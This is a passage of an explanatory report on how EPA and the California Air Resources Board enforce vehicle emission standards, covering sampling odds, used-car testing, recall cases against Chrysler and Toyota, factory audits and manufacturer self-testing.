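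Actual fines can be far below the maximum. Hyundai and Kia's civil penalty was $100 million, or about $83 per vehicle, although the credits they gave up cost them more. Hino's criminal fine and civil penalty total about $1.05 billion, slightly less than the $1.09 billion it gained from its scheme. Hino has other costs, but the fines alone would not have deterred even a company that was certain to be caught. Hino could not have paid much more.

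The condition also assumes that someone in the company makes this calculation with roughly the right numbers. Engineers who think their software is undetectable will treat P as zero. Managers may enjoy the gain now and leave the penalty to their successors and shareholders. Outside experts told the Inspector General that there had been no clear red flag at Volkswagen, partly because they had assumed that American penalties and the damage to a company's reputation would deter fraud. By 2017 the scandal had cost Volkswagen more than $23 billion in the United States and Canada. The threat of such losses did not deter the company, which suggests that it thought detection unlikely or did not weigh the risk at all.

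The condition does not cover honest mistakes, because a company that doesn't know about a fault has no decision to make about it. EPA described the faults behind the eight calibration changes of 2007 as mistakes made before production. Retests led directly to fixes for those faults, and the threat of a recall gives every manufacturer a reason to look for such mistakes itself.

However, P includes every way of being caught, not only EPA's tests. A competitor, an employee or an independent researcher can expose a fault that the standard test cycles cannot, so the true chance of detection is higher than the formula gives.

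### Cars too rare to merit attention

Diesel cars show how hard it can be to choose which vehicles to test. Makers produced 18,011 diesel cars and light trucks for the US market in model year 2008, or 0.13 per cent of the total. EPA later said it had missed Volkswagen's cheating partly because diesels were too small a share of the fleet to merit extraordinary oversight.

This reasoning works if a faulty diesel pollutes about as much as any other faulty car, but Volkswagen's diesels emitted up to 40 times the limit for nitrogen oxides. A car at 20 times the limit emits as much as 50 ordinary cars at 40 per cent of it, so 18,000 such diesels would emit as much as 900,000 ordinary cars. A regulator that ranks groups by sales alone will overlook this difference.

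Diesel engines typically run more efficiently in conditions that produce more nitrogen oxides, as the EPA Office of Inspector General (2019) noted in a report on heavy vehicles, so their makers may be tempted to relax the emission controls. This was a reason to test diesel cars more often than their numbers alone would justify.

He and Jin go further than EPA and state that EPA and CARB did not choose diesels for compliance tests, because diesels made up less than 1 per cent of the market. EPA's lists show that this was not always true. Its surveillance programme tested a diesel Volkswagen Golf in 2007 and diesel Golfs, Jettas or Beetles in 2008. The only failures that needed further investigation in 2008 were in a Volkswagen test group covering the Golf and Jetta, apparently the diesel one. These were 2005 models, older than the 2009 to 2015 cars in the later scandal. EPA has picked even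 rarer cars for pre-sale tests. One of its three calibration changes for 2008 was to the Koenigsegg CCX, a Swedish supercar.

More frequent selection would not have exposed Volkswagen's software, because the software recognised the standard test cycles, so d was zero. The researchers who found the excess emissions tested only three diesel cars, but they tested them on the road. They chose diesels because of what they knew about diesel emissions in Europe.

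The selection method greatly affects the chance of finding a fault in a rare car, if a standard test can reveal that fault. Suppose a market of 14 million cars is divided into 300 groups, one of which is a diesel group of 2,000 cars, and regulators run 50 tests a year. If the chance of selection is proportional to sales, the diesel group has a 0.7 per cent chance of being tested each year and a 5 per cent chance over seven years. If every group is equally likely to be selected, its chance over seven years is 72 per cent.

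According to He and Jin, EPA has tried to test every manufacturer every couple of years and to include both large and small groups. This protects against neglecting a small company, but a large company's rare products could still be missed. EPA could cover Volkswagen for years, for example, by testing only its petrol cars. A separate random draw among diesels would close that gap, but would leave one or two fewer tests a year for the rest of the programme.

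## Testing owners' cars and proving the case for a recall

After EPA chooses which used cars to test, it has to borrow them from their owners, who can refuse. If the cars fail, EPA has to show that the manufacturer is to blame, rather than the people who drove and serviced them.

### Borrowing cars from the public

For each type of car, EPA's contractor mails a letter and a reply form to 25 to 50 owners who live within about 70 miles of the Ann Arbor laboratory, according to a filing by EPA (2021). The contractor phones the owners who are willing to take part, in the order they replied, and spends about 20 minutes asking some 30 questions about the car's condition and maintenance. The first three owners to get through the interview supply the cars for the sample. When they hand over their cars, they review their answers and sign a notarised statement that the answers are correct. EPA also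 asks for maintenance records, but owners can take part without sharing them.

In 2021 the usual payment to owners was $20 a day with a loan car, or $50 a day without one. By June 2024, EPA was offering $75 a day and a full tank of fuel (EPA 2024). The laboratory keeps a car for one to four weeks, so an owner would earn roughly $525 to $2,100. Technicians look under the bonnet, do any routine maintenance the car needs and leave it with the engine off for 12 to 36 hours, to imitate overnight parking. They then push it onto the rollers with the engine still cold. A car usually goes through two or three test sequences and covers about 300 miles. EPA promises not to use a bad result against the owner.

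EPA's *Private Vehicle Testing* reports that the agency tests about 150 owners' cars a year. Finding them has become harder. In fiscal year 2018 it took 993 initial contacts with owners to get 127 cars, or about eight contacts per car. The contractor was sending more letters each year and getting fewer replies. EPA thought replies fell mainly because people threw the letters away as junk mail or suspected a scam.

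Owners who reply may look after their cars better than those who don't, and the interview excludes some neglected cars, so the sample probably emits a little less than the class. It also comes from one part of Michigan. EPA's leaflet for owners describes the combined results as a statistically valid sample, but the 2021 filing calls the programme's inferences "informational rather than statistical", which is more accurate when the sample is three cars.

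### Why the manufacturer is in the room

EPA tells the manufacturer which cars it has borrowed and when it will test them. The manufacturer may send someone to watch the preparation and the tests, and it gets the results. If a car fails, the manufacturer's engineers nearly always help examine it for the cause.

EPA learned to work this way after an expensive failure. According to He and Jin, it tested more than a thousand cars in the years after the 1970 Act and found that some exceeded the emissions limits. But the engineers hadn't kept good records of how the owners had maintained the cars, so manufacturers could blame the results on neglect, and EPA had no case it could take to court.

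EPA then began to document every step and to let manufacturers inspect each car before the test. Nobody knows at that point whether the car will pass, so a company has little to gain from inventing objections to its condition, which might exclude a car that would have passed. If the company accepts the car, it will struggle to object to the car's condition later. If its observer notices a mistake during the test, EPA can correct it immediately.

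### Three cars, then five, then ten

If the first three cars pass, EPA moves on to another class. If any of them fails, EPA recruits two more. If more fail, it talks to the manufacturer, which may present its own data or argue that the cars are outliers. If they can't agree on a remedy, EPA can start the in-use confirmatory phase.

Three cars are a very small sample. Let p be the share of cars in the class that would fail the test. The chance that three cars picked at random all pass is:

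(1 − p)³

If 20 per cent of the class would fail, the chance that all three sampled cars pass and EPA clears the class is 0.8³, or 51 per cent. If half would fail, it is 12.5 per cent. Surveillance therefore reliably finds faults that affect nearly every car but often misses those that affect a minority.

For the confirmatory phase, the contractor excludes cars that EPA tested during surveillance and interviews owners for about 50 minutes instead of 20. EPA checks receipts for oil changes, looks for signs of tampering, racing or towing too much weight, and measures the engine's compression. It then tests ten or more cars. As a rule of thumb, EPA has reason to act if more than two of the cars fail, though no fixed number of failures leads to an order. It also has reason to act if the cars' average emissions of any pollutant are more than 20 per cent over the standard, with high statistical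 confidence.

The chance that more than two of ten cars fail is one minus the chances of zero, one and two failures:

1 − [(1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ + 45p²(1 − p)⁸]

This gives 32 per cent for a class in which 20 per cent of cars would fail, and 95 per cent for one in which half would. The last column of the table combines the phases, assuming that EPA goes on to test ten cars only if at least two of the five surveillance cars fail, and that the manufacturer offers no remedy before then.

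| Share of the class that would fail | First three cars all pass | More than two of ten fail | EPA reaches the ten-car phase and more than two fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 51% | 32% | 8% |
| 30% | 34% | 62% | 27% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 95% | 74% |
| 90% | 0.1% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The first row is reassuring for manufacturers, because a class in which nine cars out of ten comply has almost no chance of a recall order. But in a class of 200,000 cars, a 20 per cent failure rate means 40,000 cars over the limit, and EPA would reach a bad confirmatory result only one time in twelve. In practice EPA's odds are somewhat better, because engineers examine the cars that fail. If one surveillance car has a cracked part that the factory fitted to the whole class, EPA doesn't need a large sample to suspect the rest.

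### California's ten cars

CARB also tests owners' cars. The California Code of Regulations' *Vehicle, Engine, and Trailer Selection* requires at least ten properly maintained cars for enforcement tests. CARB may test fewer only if the manufacturer agrees in writing to accept the smaller sample as representative. Each car must have a California certificate and registration, be within its useful life, and have had no major engine repair. It must also show no sign of abuse or neglect that would permanently affect its emissions.

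CARB used to hire contractors to find the cars, as EPA does. He and Jin report that CARB stopped after one contractor recruited cars that did not qualify, which left the agency with data it could not use for enforcement.

*Testing*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, requires CARB to give the manufacturer at least 30 days' notice and let a representative watch. CARB tests the cars after any "restorative maintenance", and it can skip a test on the remaining cars once the earlier ones have clearly passed it.

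The larger difference between CARB and EPA is in how they judge the results. EPA has to show that a substantial number of cars fail, while CARB checks whether the test cars' average for any pollutant is over the standard. Under the California Code of Regulations, a class of cars is also subject to recall if the same emission-related failure turns up in three or more test cars, unless CARB's executive officer decides that a recall is unnecessary. CARB may presume that such a failure will push emissions over the standard unless the manufacturer shows otherwise (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 2123*).

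Counting failures and averaging emissions can give opposite results. Suppose ten cars are tested against a limit of 30 milligrams per mile. If nine emit 25 and one emits 90, the average is 31.5, which is over the limit for CARB, but EPA would see only one failure and an average just 5 per cent too high. If six emit 20 and four emit 33, the average of 25.2 is within the limit for CARB, but EPA would see four failures. Averaging takes account of how much the worst car pollutes, which makes sense if the aim is clean air, but it also lets clean cars offset dirty ones.

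In broad terms, California's rule is that a recall follows if the average of about ten cars exceeds the standard. Federal law has no such formula, but the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, describes the American programme in general this way and does not separately mention counting failures (ICCT 2016).

### What federal law asks EPA to prove

Under section 207(c) of the Clean Air Act, EPA must require a manufacturer to submit a plan to fix a class of vehicles if the agency determines that "a substantial number" of them, "although properly maintained and used", do not conform to the regulations in actual use during their useful life.

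The Act sets no figure for a "substantial number" of cars. Chrysler argued in the 1970s that it had to be at least half the class. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in *Chrysler Corporation v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1980) and accepted any number large enough to show a "systematic or pervasive problem". That helps EPA a good deal, because a shared cause is much easier to establish from ten cars than an exact failure rate. If three of the ten fail, EPA can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is above about 9 per cent.

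The words "properly maintained and used" are the reason for most of the screening. "Do not conform" refers to the regulations for the car's model year, which include the emission limits and other requirements, such as those for onboard diagnostics.

EPA can base its decision on any evidence, not only its own tests. A court reviewing the decision need not agree with it and asks only whether the record contains "substantial evidence", meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion. An agency can therefore lose despite good testing if it doesn't document enough of its evidence in the record.

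### Chrysler's carburettor screws

The first contested recall to reach the courts involved about 208,000 Chrysler cars from model year 1975 with either of two large engines. The cars relied on a catalytic converter to meet the carbon monoxide limit of 15 grams per mile, and the converter needed oxygen. An air pump would have supplied it at a cost of about $50 a car, or roughly $10 million for all the cars in the recall. Chrysler fitted pumps to the cars it sold in California, where the standard was stricter. Elsewhere, it relied on mechanics to set the carburettor so that the idling engine burned very little fuel for the air it took in, which left oxygen in the exhaust.

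Most of the cars passed when a mechanic got this setting right, but turning a screw one-twentieth of a turn too far substantially raised carbon monoxide at idle. He and Jin trace the discovery to Chicago's inspection programme, where about 40 per cent of almost new Chryslers failed a lenient test. The court also mentions test reports from four states and Chrysler's own figures, which showed that about 45 per cent of the cars exceeded the limit as they left the assembly line. Chrysler said those cars only needed breaking in.

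EPA hired Olson Laboratories to test 20 owners' cars from Wayne County, Michigan. It rejected any that had, for instance, run on leaded petrol, been raced or missed oil changes. Technicians tested each car in the condition it arrived in, adjusted it exactly to Chrysler's specifications, and tested it again.

| Engine | As received | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 360 cubic inches (10 cars) | 10 failed, average 69.02 g/mile | 2 failed, average 11.35 g/mile |
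| 400 cubic inches (10 cars) | 8 failed, average 33.61 g/mile | 3 failed, average 15.45 g/mile |

These results show that bad adjustment caused most of the excess emissions. That seems to help Chrysler, which argued that a badly adjusted car had not been properly maintained. EPA's lawyers replied that an owner only had to take the car to a genuine garage at the right intervals, whatever the garage did to it.

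The head of EPA rejected both readings and concluded that the condition's purpose is to divide responsibility among the manufacturer, the owner and the mechanic. A manufacturer should not be held responsible for other people's carelessness, but it should be if the cars would have been properly maintained "but for" its own actions.

EPA therefore had to explain why so many mechanics were getting the setting wrong. It surveyed 27 of them at 25 Chrysler dealerships. Fifteen said the adjustment took 20 to 40 minutes (Chrysler put it at about 14), and dealers often did not get full payment for the time. The work needed an exhaust analyser, which 41 per cent of garages outside the dealerships did not have. Above all, the correct setting made the engine idle roughly. Only two of the 27 mechanics said a car set to Chrysler's specification ran acceptably, and all 27 said customers complained about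 it. Mechanics could seldom satisfy both the customer and the emission standard, and the pressure from customers was more immediate.

Chrysler had also had a warning in late 1973, when it tried the system on about 100 cars, half of them with air pumps. The cars with pumps met the standards, but the others exceeded them because of widespread misadjustment. Chrysler's witnesses said the company had not foreseen the problem, and one of the EPA engineers who had certified the cars admitted that he hadn't either.

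The court upheld the recall. It held that a manufacturer is responsible for bad adjustment if the car's design and maintenance procedures are the main cause and the company foresaw the problem, or should have, but did not take available steps to prevent it. EPA's earlier approval of the design made no difference, because testing cars in use is meant to find what certification missed.

Chrysler reasonably complained that the sample was only 20 cars, all from one county, and that many owners had refused to take part. The administrative law judge who first heard the case said he would have agreed with Chrysler about the single county if the results had been less conclusive. But 18 of the 20 cars had failed, and in a separate programme covering four cities, 85 per cent of the Chryslers failed, with an average of more than 48 grams per mile. The fault was so large that a small, imperfect sample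 was enough to prove it, though the same sample could not have proved a failure rate of 20 per cent.

Both sides also used statistics from the Olson tests, and Chrysler's deserve some suspicion. It estimated that only 3.7 per cent of the cars with the smaller engine would fail after proper adjustment, although two of the ten tested had failed. That figure is the bottom of the range that fits the data at 95 per cent confidence, and the top, worked out the same way, is about 51 per cent. EPA also quoted the bottom of a range when it said that at least 79 per cent of these cars failed in normal use. This was cautious, because EPA was trying to show that the failure rate was high, whereas Chrysler was trying to show that it was low, so the bottom of the range was the figure that most helped its case.

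The result also depended on testing the cars as they arrived. If a regulator had adjusted them first and averaged the results, the cars with the smaller engine would have passed comfortably, and those with the larger one would have exceeded the limit by 3 per cent. California's present rule could lead to a similar result if "restorative maintenance" included a full adjustment of the carburettor. The court thought that a standard that cars could meet only after expert attention in a laboratory would do the public little good.

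In January 1979, EPA also issued a rule requiring cars from model year 1981 on to meet the standards at any setting a mechanic might choose for the adjustable parts. For those cars, EPA would not have to prove again that a manufacturer had misled mechanics.

### Toyota's leak monitors

CARB's case against Toyota depended on what it means for a car to conform. CARB brought the case under California's rules, not section 207(c), but the same question could arise under either.

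From model year 1996, California required onboard diagnostics to detect leaks in the system that traps fuel vapour. CARB approved Toyota's monitor in 1995 because it ran properly during the Federal Test Procedure in the laboratory, and approved the same system for the next two model years. When staff later drove Toyotas with a hole in the vapour system, the monitor did not check for leaks often enough to turn on the warning light reliably. In September 1998 CARB ordered a recall of about 337,700 vehicles.

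Toyota answered that the rule required the monitor to run only under conditions that occur at least once in the first part of the laboratory test, after the engine starts. Its monitor met that requirement. Toyota also argued that its vapour systems were too durable to leak. This second argument is weak, because a monitor is meant to catch failures the manufacturer doesn't expect. But the first argument was enough for Toyota to win the case. In February 2000 an administrative law judge recommended dismissing CARB's recall order.

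CARB had shown that the monitors worked badly on the road. Chrysler lost on similar evidence, but the Clean Air Act required EPA to judge Chrysler's cars in actual use, while California's rule defined an adequate leak monitor by its performance in a laboratory test. CARB could not enforce a requirement for on-road performance that it had intended but left out of the rule. In 2002 CARB replaced the rule with one that required cars to record how often people drove them and how often each monitor ran. The new rule also required the monitors to run at a minimum rate in ordinary driving.

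The federal government had meanwhile sued Toyota in July 1999 over 2.2 million vehicles from model years 1996 to 1998. It alleged that Toyota had failed to disclose the limits on when the monitor would run, and did not try to prove that the vapour systems leaked. The dispute was therefore about Toyota's application, not the wording that had defeated CARB. The case ended in March 2003 with a consent decree, a settlement that a judge approves, although He and Jin write that Toyota lost in court. Toyota paid a $500,000 penalty, extended the warranty on the vapour systems, paid for an environmental project and agreed to meet some new vapour standards early. The total cost was about $34 million, or $15 a vehicle.

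### Ordered, influenced and voluntary recalls

EPA begins an ordered recall with a formal notice. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Recall Regulations*, EPA must give the factual basis for its finding and allow the manufacturer at least 45 days to submit a repair plan. The manufacturer can ask for a hearing instead. If the hearing does not lead EPA to withdraw its finding, the plan is due within 30 days after the hearing ends.

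The plan must describe the repair, the supply of parts and any effect on fuel consumption, safety or how the car drives. The company may require proof of proper maintenance only if maintenance is relevant to the fault, and it can't refuse a car just because an independent garage serviced it. Its letter to owners must say that their car may be exceeding federal standards, and may not suggest that the problem doesn't exist. The company then reports to EPA every quarter, for up to six quarters, on how many cars it has repaired. The regulations don't set a minimum share of cars to repair, but the Hino settlement requires 85 per cent.

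Manufacturers have tried to make ordered recalls smaller. In early 1980 General Motors said it would repair a class of Cadillacs only if they were still within their useful life, then five years or 50,000 miles, when owners brought them in. In the dispute that led to *General Motors Corporation v. Ruckelshaus*, the company argued that too few cars would qualify to make the recall worth carrying out. That May, EPA issued a rule that a manufacturer must repair every properly maintained car that had the fault during its useful life, however old the car is when repaired. The Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *General Motors Corp. v. Ruckelshaus* (1984), reports that the court classed the rule as an interpretation of the Act in September 1984. The rule is still in the regulations. Without it, a company could avoid most of the repairs by contesting a recall for long enough. Chrysler's 1975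 cars, for example, were about five years old when the court decided their case.

The following month the same court also rejected an argument by EPA and General Motors that, instead of repairing a dirty class of cars, a company could make up for it by building cleaner ones in future. The judges found that section 207(c) requires the manufacturer to fix the cars already on the road, according to ELR's summary, *Center for Auto Safety v. Ruckelshaus* (1984).

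Most recalls now happen without an order from the regulator. In an influenced recall, the manufacturer formally decides to act, but under pressure from the regulator. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) enforcement rule for onboard diagnostics defines one as a repair programme that a manufacturer starts because of CARB's enforcement tests or other information. In a voluntary recall, the manufacturer finds the problem and acts before a regulator steps in. EPA also counts "service campaigns", in which the manufacturer asks owners to bring their cars in only if they notice the problem, and usually extends the warranty.

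The line between influenced and voluntary recalls is blurry, because a company may recall cars on its own to avoid being pressed to do so. In California, for example, a manufacturer must report when enough customers make warranty claims for the same emission part, and above a set level the class of vehicles becomes subject to recall. According to He and Jin, nearly half the vehicles recalled in California between 1990 and 2005 were identified this way. If CARB finds from such a report that the cars do not comply, the California Code of Regulations' *Notification and Subsequent Action* gives the company 15 days to say whether it intends to recall them.

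In the 1970s, manufacturers found it cheaper to pay good lawyers than to repair hundreds of thousands of cars, and most recalls were ordered. After EPA had won in court and improved its records, a manufacturer that fought a recall faced bad publicity, legal costs and, quite probably, the same recall anyway. From the 1990s, most recalls were voluntary.

### Why fewer cars go back to the garage

In the first 10 to 15 years of the programme, EPA recalled about a third of the cars and light trucks produced each year. The figure fell to 5 to 10 per cent in the 1990s, a decline that He and Jin call a great success and attribute to better emission controls and better ways of finding faults.

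There is a fairly strong case that better engineering reduced recalls. Manufacturers once estimated durability by driving a car round a track for 50,000 miles, mostly at a steady speed. This was slow and expensive, and it made the catalytic converter look more durable than it was because the converter rarely got as hot as it does in hard driving. Between 1985 and 1990, companies learned to age parts quickly on a test bench, which gave better predictions for less money, and catalysts improved. Recall rates dropped sharply in the same years.

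Better detection on its own should produce more recalls, so it could explain the fall in recalls only by making companies more careful before a car goes on sale. Manufacturers' growing willingness to cooperate doesn't explain much of the fall, because it turned ordered recalls into voluntary ones and the recall rate includes both.

Another possible explanation is that EPA was testing less. That doesn't fit the 1980s, when the agency averaged more than 600 in-use tests a year, but it is more plausible for recent years. At two or three test sequences each, the 127 cars tested in fiscal year 2018 would have produced perhaps 250 to 380 tests, although manufacturers now run many more tests of their own.

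Some of the fall may also reflect a change in remedies. Regulators often accept a longer warranty instead of a recall because it is quicker and causes less argument. If the company does not also run a service campaign, the cars can be missing from the recall figures even though the fault remains in every car whose owner hasn't yet had trouble with it. He and Jin don't count these agreements, so it is hard to say how much of the fall they explain.

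The recall rate rose again after 1994, when more advanced onboard diagnostics became compulsory, even though cars had not suddenly become dirtier. The new systems revealed broken parts that nobody would have noticed before, and the systems themselves also broke down. Of the 37 emission recalls in 2012, nine were for problems with the diagnostics.

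## Tests that manufacturers run and regulators audit

EPA tests about 150 owners' cars a year, far too few to cover every model on the road. It depends on manufacturers to test the rest under its rules. In the 1970s and 1980s, EPA ordered audits of new cars at the factory. Since the early 2000s, it has relied mainly on tests of customers' cars, which manufacturers must run on nearly every test group they sell.

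### Audits at the factory

A selective enforcement audit starts with a test order. The rules, reprinted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2024), allow EPA to send the order by registered mail or have an officer deliver it by hand. EPA engineers arrive at assembly plants without notice, according to He and Jin. The order specifies a vehicle configuration, which is a particular combination of engine, weight class, transmission and axle ratio. It also specifies when, where and how the company selects the cars, though EPA officers may select them instead.

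The company has one working day to tell EPA which laboratory it will use. It may not give the chosen cars any inspection or assembly step that the rest of production doesn't get, and its mechanics normally may not adjust anything unless an officer is present. Emissions take time to settle, so the company may first drive each car 4,000 miles, or further if its certification vehicle was driven further. At the minimum pace of 300 miles a day, 4,000 miles takes about two weeks. The company then runs the tests and adds the deterioration factor from its certificate application. If EPA also tests a car, EPA's result replaces the company's.

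A company may turn away officers who have no warrant, but EPA can get one from a court without warning the company. The rules also limit how many audits EPA can order. The limit is the manufacturer's projected US sales divided by 300,000 and rounded to the nearest whole number, so a company that projects US sales of 1.5 million cars a year faces at most five audits. Failed audits don't count towards the limit, and EPA can order more if it has evidence of a problem.

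### How many failures an audit allows

The rules set an "acceptable quality level" of 40 per cent. This is the highest share of failing cars that an audit treats as satisfactory, and a car fails if it exceeds any one of the standards. The company tests the cars in the order it selected them and keeps a running count of failures for each pollutant. eCFR's *Appendix XI to Part 86* gives the counts that end the audit. These are some of them for a configuration that sells at least 500 cars a year:

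| Cars tested so far | Pass if failures are at or below | Fail if failures are at or above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | (too early to fail) |
| 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 | 3 | 9 |
| 20 | 8 | 14 |
| 40 | 18 | 24 |
| 60 | 32 | 33 |

If the count falls between the two numbers, the company tests another car, up to a maximum of 60. A very clean configuration can therefore pass after five cars, and a very dirty one can fail after six.

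The plan strongly protects the manufacturer, because an audit could reliably catch only a factory where most cars exceeded the limit. If 40 per cent of a configuration's cars exceed the limit for one pollutant, the configuration has about a 96 per cent chance of passing on that pollutant under the full table. The chance is about 70 per cent if half the cars exceed the limit, and about 3 per cent if 70 per cent do.

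When a car fails a test in an EPA audit, the certificate immediately stops covering that car, and the company has to repair and retest it before selling it. If the whole audit fails, EPA can suspend the certificate for the configuration after ten days, including for cars from other plants if the results point to the same problem there. The company then has to explain the cause, fix it and show that newly built cars pass. If the fix requires a design change, EPA can revoke the certificate.

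### Why manufacturers tested thousands of extra cars

A suspended certificate stops sales just as a withheld one does, and the company may also have to recall cars it has already sold. Testing a few more cars costs almost nothing by comparison. He and Jin report that manufacturers voluntarily tested thousands of new cars a year to find problems before EPA did.

A handful of audits could have this effect partly because companies could find the same faults themselves. A badly assembled car that emits too much on the standard test cycle in EPA's laboratory also does so in the company's, so a company worried about an audit could run the test itself and know fairly well whether its cars would pass.

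The audits soon found few failures, a drop that He and Jin date to the late 1970s. In 1981 EPA formally decided to rely more on the manufacturers' own testing and less on audits. It extended the audits to heavy-duty engines in 1986, but by 2000 those engines rarely failed either. In the 2000s EPA stopped ordering audits unless it suspected fraud, which freed staff to work on cars in use.

Companies were testing so much partly to avoid failing an audit, so the small number of failures did not prove that audits had become unnecessary. No rule required the extra tests, and companies could have cut back on them without the threat of an audit. By then, though, EPA had made another kind of testing compulsory.

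### The bargain of 1999

EPA's *Control of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (1999) sets out the new rule, the Compliance Assurance Program, or CAP 2000. The program let manufacturers do less work before a model went on sale but required them to do more afterwards.

Most of the savings came from the durability tests used to set the deterioration factor. Manufacturers could now group vehicles by the features that most affect how emission controls wear, especially the catalyst. EPA expected this to cut the number of durability demonstrations by as much as 75 per cent. Each company could also design its own ageing procedure, with EPA's approval. EPA estimated that manufacturers would save about $55 million a year overall.

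In return, manufacturers had to run the in-use verification programme (IUVP). If customers' cars pollute more than the ageing procedure predicted, the company has to explain whether the procedure still works, and EPA can withdraw its approval of the procedure for future models. EPA expected the new data to make most factory audits unnecessary.

Manufacturers could use the lighter procedures from model year 2001, or a year earlier if they chose, but the tests of older cars had to wait until those models were about four years old, in 2004 or 2005. Although EPA had some evidence from a pilot of manufacturer testing in the 1990s, it accepted the new predictions for several years without full results to check them against.

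In-use tests also find production faults later than factory audits do. An audit can stop dirty cars before they leave the plant, but the first round of IUVP tests can finish as late as a year after production ends, when customers may already be driving every car from that model year.

### Which cars manufacturers must test

The second round of IUVP tests covers cars with at least 50,000 miles. Under the current rules on eCFR, at least one car per test group must have covered 105,000 miles or 75 per cent of its useful life, whichever is less. The manufacturer must start the round within four years of the end of production and finish it within five.

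The number of cars depends on how many the test group sells in a year. For a large manufacturer, the minimums are:

| Annual sales of the test group | Cars at 10,000 miles or more | Cars at 50,000 miles or more |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| 5,001 to 14,999 | 0 | 2 |
| Up to 50,000, outside the small-group allowance | 2 | 4 |
| 50,001 to 250,000 | 3 | 5 |
| More than 250,000 | 4 | 6 |

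A manufacturer can use the first two rows only for groups that together sell no more than 14,999 cars, so it can't avoid testing by splitting its range into many small groups. The minimums for ordinary groups are somewhat higher than the one to five cars in older descriptions of the programme.

Manufacturers test roughly 2,000 cars a year in this way, about 13 for each one that EPA tests. That total is plausible given the table, since testing 300 groups would require 1,800 cars, with two per group in the first round and four in the second.

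For models certified for sale in all 50 states, no more than half the cars tested at low altitude may come from California. The others must come from places with cold winters, because EPA thought cars in warm regions might wear less. The company also tests one older car from each group on the city cycle at high altitude. It runs the city cycle and a hard-driving cycle on the cars as they arrive. EPA left out the air-conditioning cycle because it needs an expensive special chamber.

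If a car exceeds any limit, the company must tell EPA within 72 hours, and it reports all its results every quarter. A company that fails to run or report the tests breaks a condition of the certificate, which then no longer covers the affected cars.

### When bad results lead to more tests

The trigger EPA adopted in 1999 for the in-use confirmatory programme (IUCP) required at least half the cars to fail and the cars' average emissions to be at least 1.30 times the standard.

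Suppose the imaginary company from earlier sections tests five cars from its group in the 30 bin. Three emit 45 milligrams per mile, or 1.5 times the limit, and two emit 24, or 0.8 times the limit. Sixty per cent of the cars fail, but the average across all five is (3 × 1.5 + 2 × 0.8) ÷ 5 = 1.22 times the limit, so the company doesn't have to do anything more under this rule.

The current wording is less clear. In the eCFR, the trigger is a mean at or above 1.30 times the standard "for at least 50 percent of vehicles tested", but a mean describes the whole sample, so it can't hold for half of the cars. If the phrase means that at least half the cars must each reach 1.30 times the standard, the example does trigger further tests, because three of the five are at 1.5. A temporary rule for particulate matter does count car by car, requiring more tests if 80 per cent of the cars exceed 1.30 times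 the limit. But another paragraph of the same section still refers to mean emissions and a failure rate as separate criteria, so the two-part reading seems more likely to be intended.

Either way, the trigger can miss a group in which every car exceeds the legal limit. If five cars each emit 1.25 times the limit, neither their average nor any single car reaches 1.30 times. The trigger also excludes the oldest car in the sample, which has been driven 105,000 miles or 75 per cent of its useful life, although wear is most likely to show there. EPA still receives these results and can test the group itself.

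The company could also try to avoid the trigger by testing more cars. Suppose three cars are at 1.8 times the limit and two are at 0.8. The average is 1.4 and 60 per cent fail, so the company must go further. If it added two more cars at 0.8, the average would drop to 1.23 and the failure rate to 43 per cent. EPA therefore requires companies to get its approval before testing extra cars.

Once the trigger applies, the company has three months to begin the IUCP and seven to finish it. It must test at least ten cars under a plan that EPA approves, though it may stop after five if none exceeds a limit and the average for every pollutant is below 75 per cent of the standard. EPA can use the results to decide whether to seek a recall. A company never has to run the IUCP on more than half of the groups it tests from a model year, a cap that would help the company most if its whole range were faulty.

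### The case for making companies test themselves

The main argument for compulsory self-testing is coverage. In 2007, EPA's tests of used cars covered the equivalent of about 11 per cent of test groups. Suppose half the cars in a group would fail. If EPA had an 11 per cent chance of choosing that group and tested three of its cars, it would have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a failure that year. A manufacturer that tests four older cars from every group would have a 94 per cent chance.

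Self-testing also puts most of the cost on the companies, whose engineers are best placed to trace a fault and correct it in the next model. It makes each government test more informative, too. Without company results, an EPA test provides information only about the cars EPA has borrowed. Comparing the test with results the company has already reported for the same group of cars also helps show whether the company's laboratory is reliable, and so whether its other results can be trusted.

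He and Jin, whose history EPA helped to fund, recommend that other governments also combine large-scale testing by manufacturers with enough government testing to verify it. They think governments with few staff should start with tests before sale and on the assembly line, and expand in-use testing once those work.

The obvious objection is that the company being tested controls the evidence. It contacts the owners, chooses the laboratory and decides whether a car qualifies. It can also reject a car after testing it, if the car turns out to meet an official ground for exclusion, and then test a replacement. Suppose half the cars in a group would fail and the company tests four. The chance that at least two fail is 69 per cent. If the company always finds a reason to replace one failing car with another picked at random, the chance falls to 50 per cent, even if no results are falsified.

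The rules make this kind of selection harder to hide. The company must keep records for eight years of how many owners it approached, how many refused, and why it rejected any cars. EPA's officers can enter the laboratory, watch the tests and copy the records. The company must also document that its measurements correlate with those of EPA's laboratory in Ann Arbor. These safeguards work only if EPA uses them. Hino obtained certificates with false data for most of a decade, although EPA had the power to inspect and retest.

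Outsiders can also do some checking with the spreadsheet of companies' results in EPA's *Manufacturer-Run In-Use Testing Program Data*, which omits confidential business details and personal information. The ageing procedures have been harder to examine. During the 1999 rulemaking, Ethyl, which makes fuel additives, and Envirotest, which ran vehicle inspections, objected that the public could not judge procedures that EPA approved company by company. EPA replied that the Clean Air Act let it approve them individually and required it to publish only the test results. The D.C. Circuit sided with Ethyl in 2002. The regulations now include a standard ageing cycle, though companies can still use alternatives.

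Self-testing is therefore a good way to find faults that a company would report honestly, and most faults probably are. It doesn't reduce the need for government tests to catch the others. If EPA stopped testing, the 2,000 results a year from manufacturers would show only what those companies were willing to report.

### General Motors' carbon dioxide figures

In July 2024, General Motors (GM) settled with the government over about 5.9 million vehicles from model years 2012 to 2018. About 4.6 million were full-size pickups and SUVs, and the rest were midsize SUVs. According to EPA's *General Motors Agrees to Retire 50 million Metric Tons* (2024), the vehicles emitted on average over 10 per cent more carbon dioxide than GM had claimed in its initial compliance reports.

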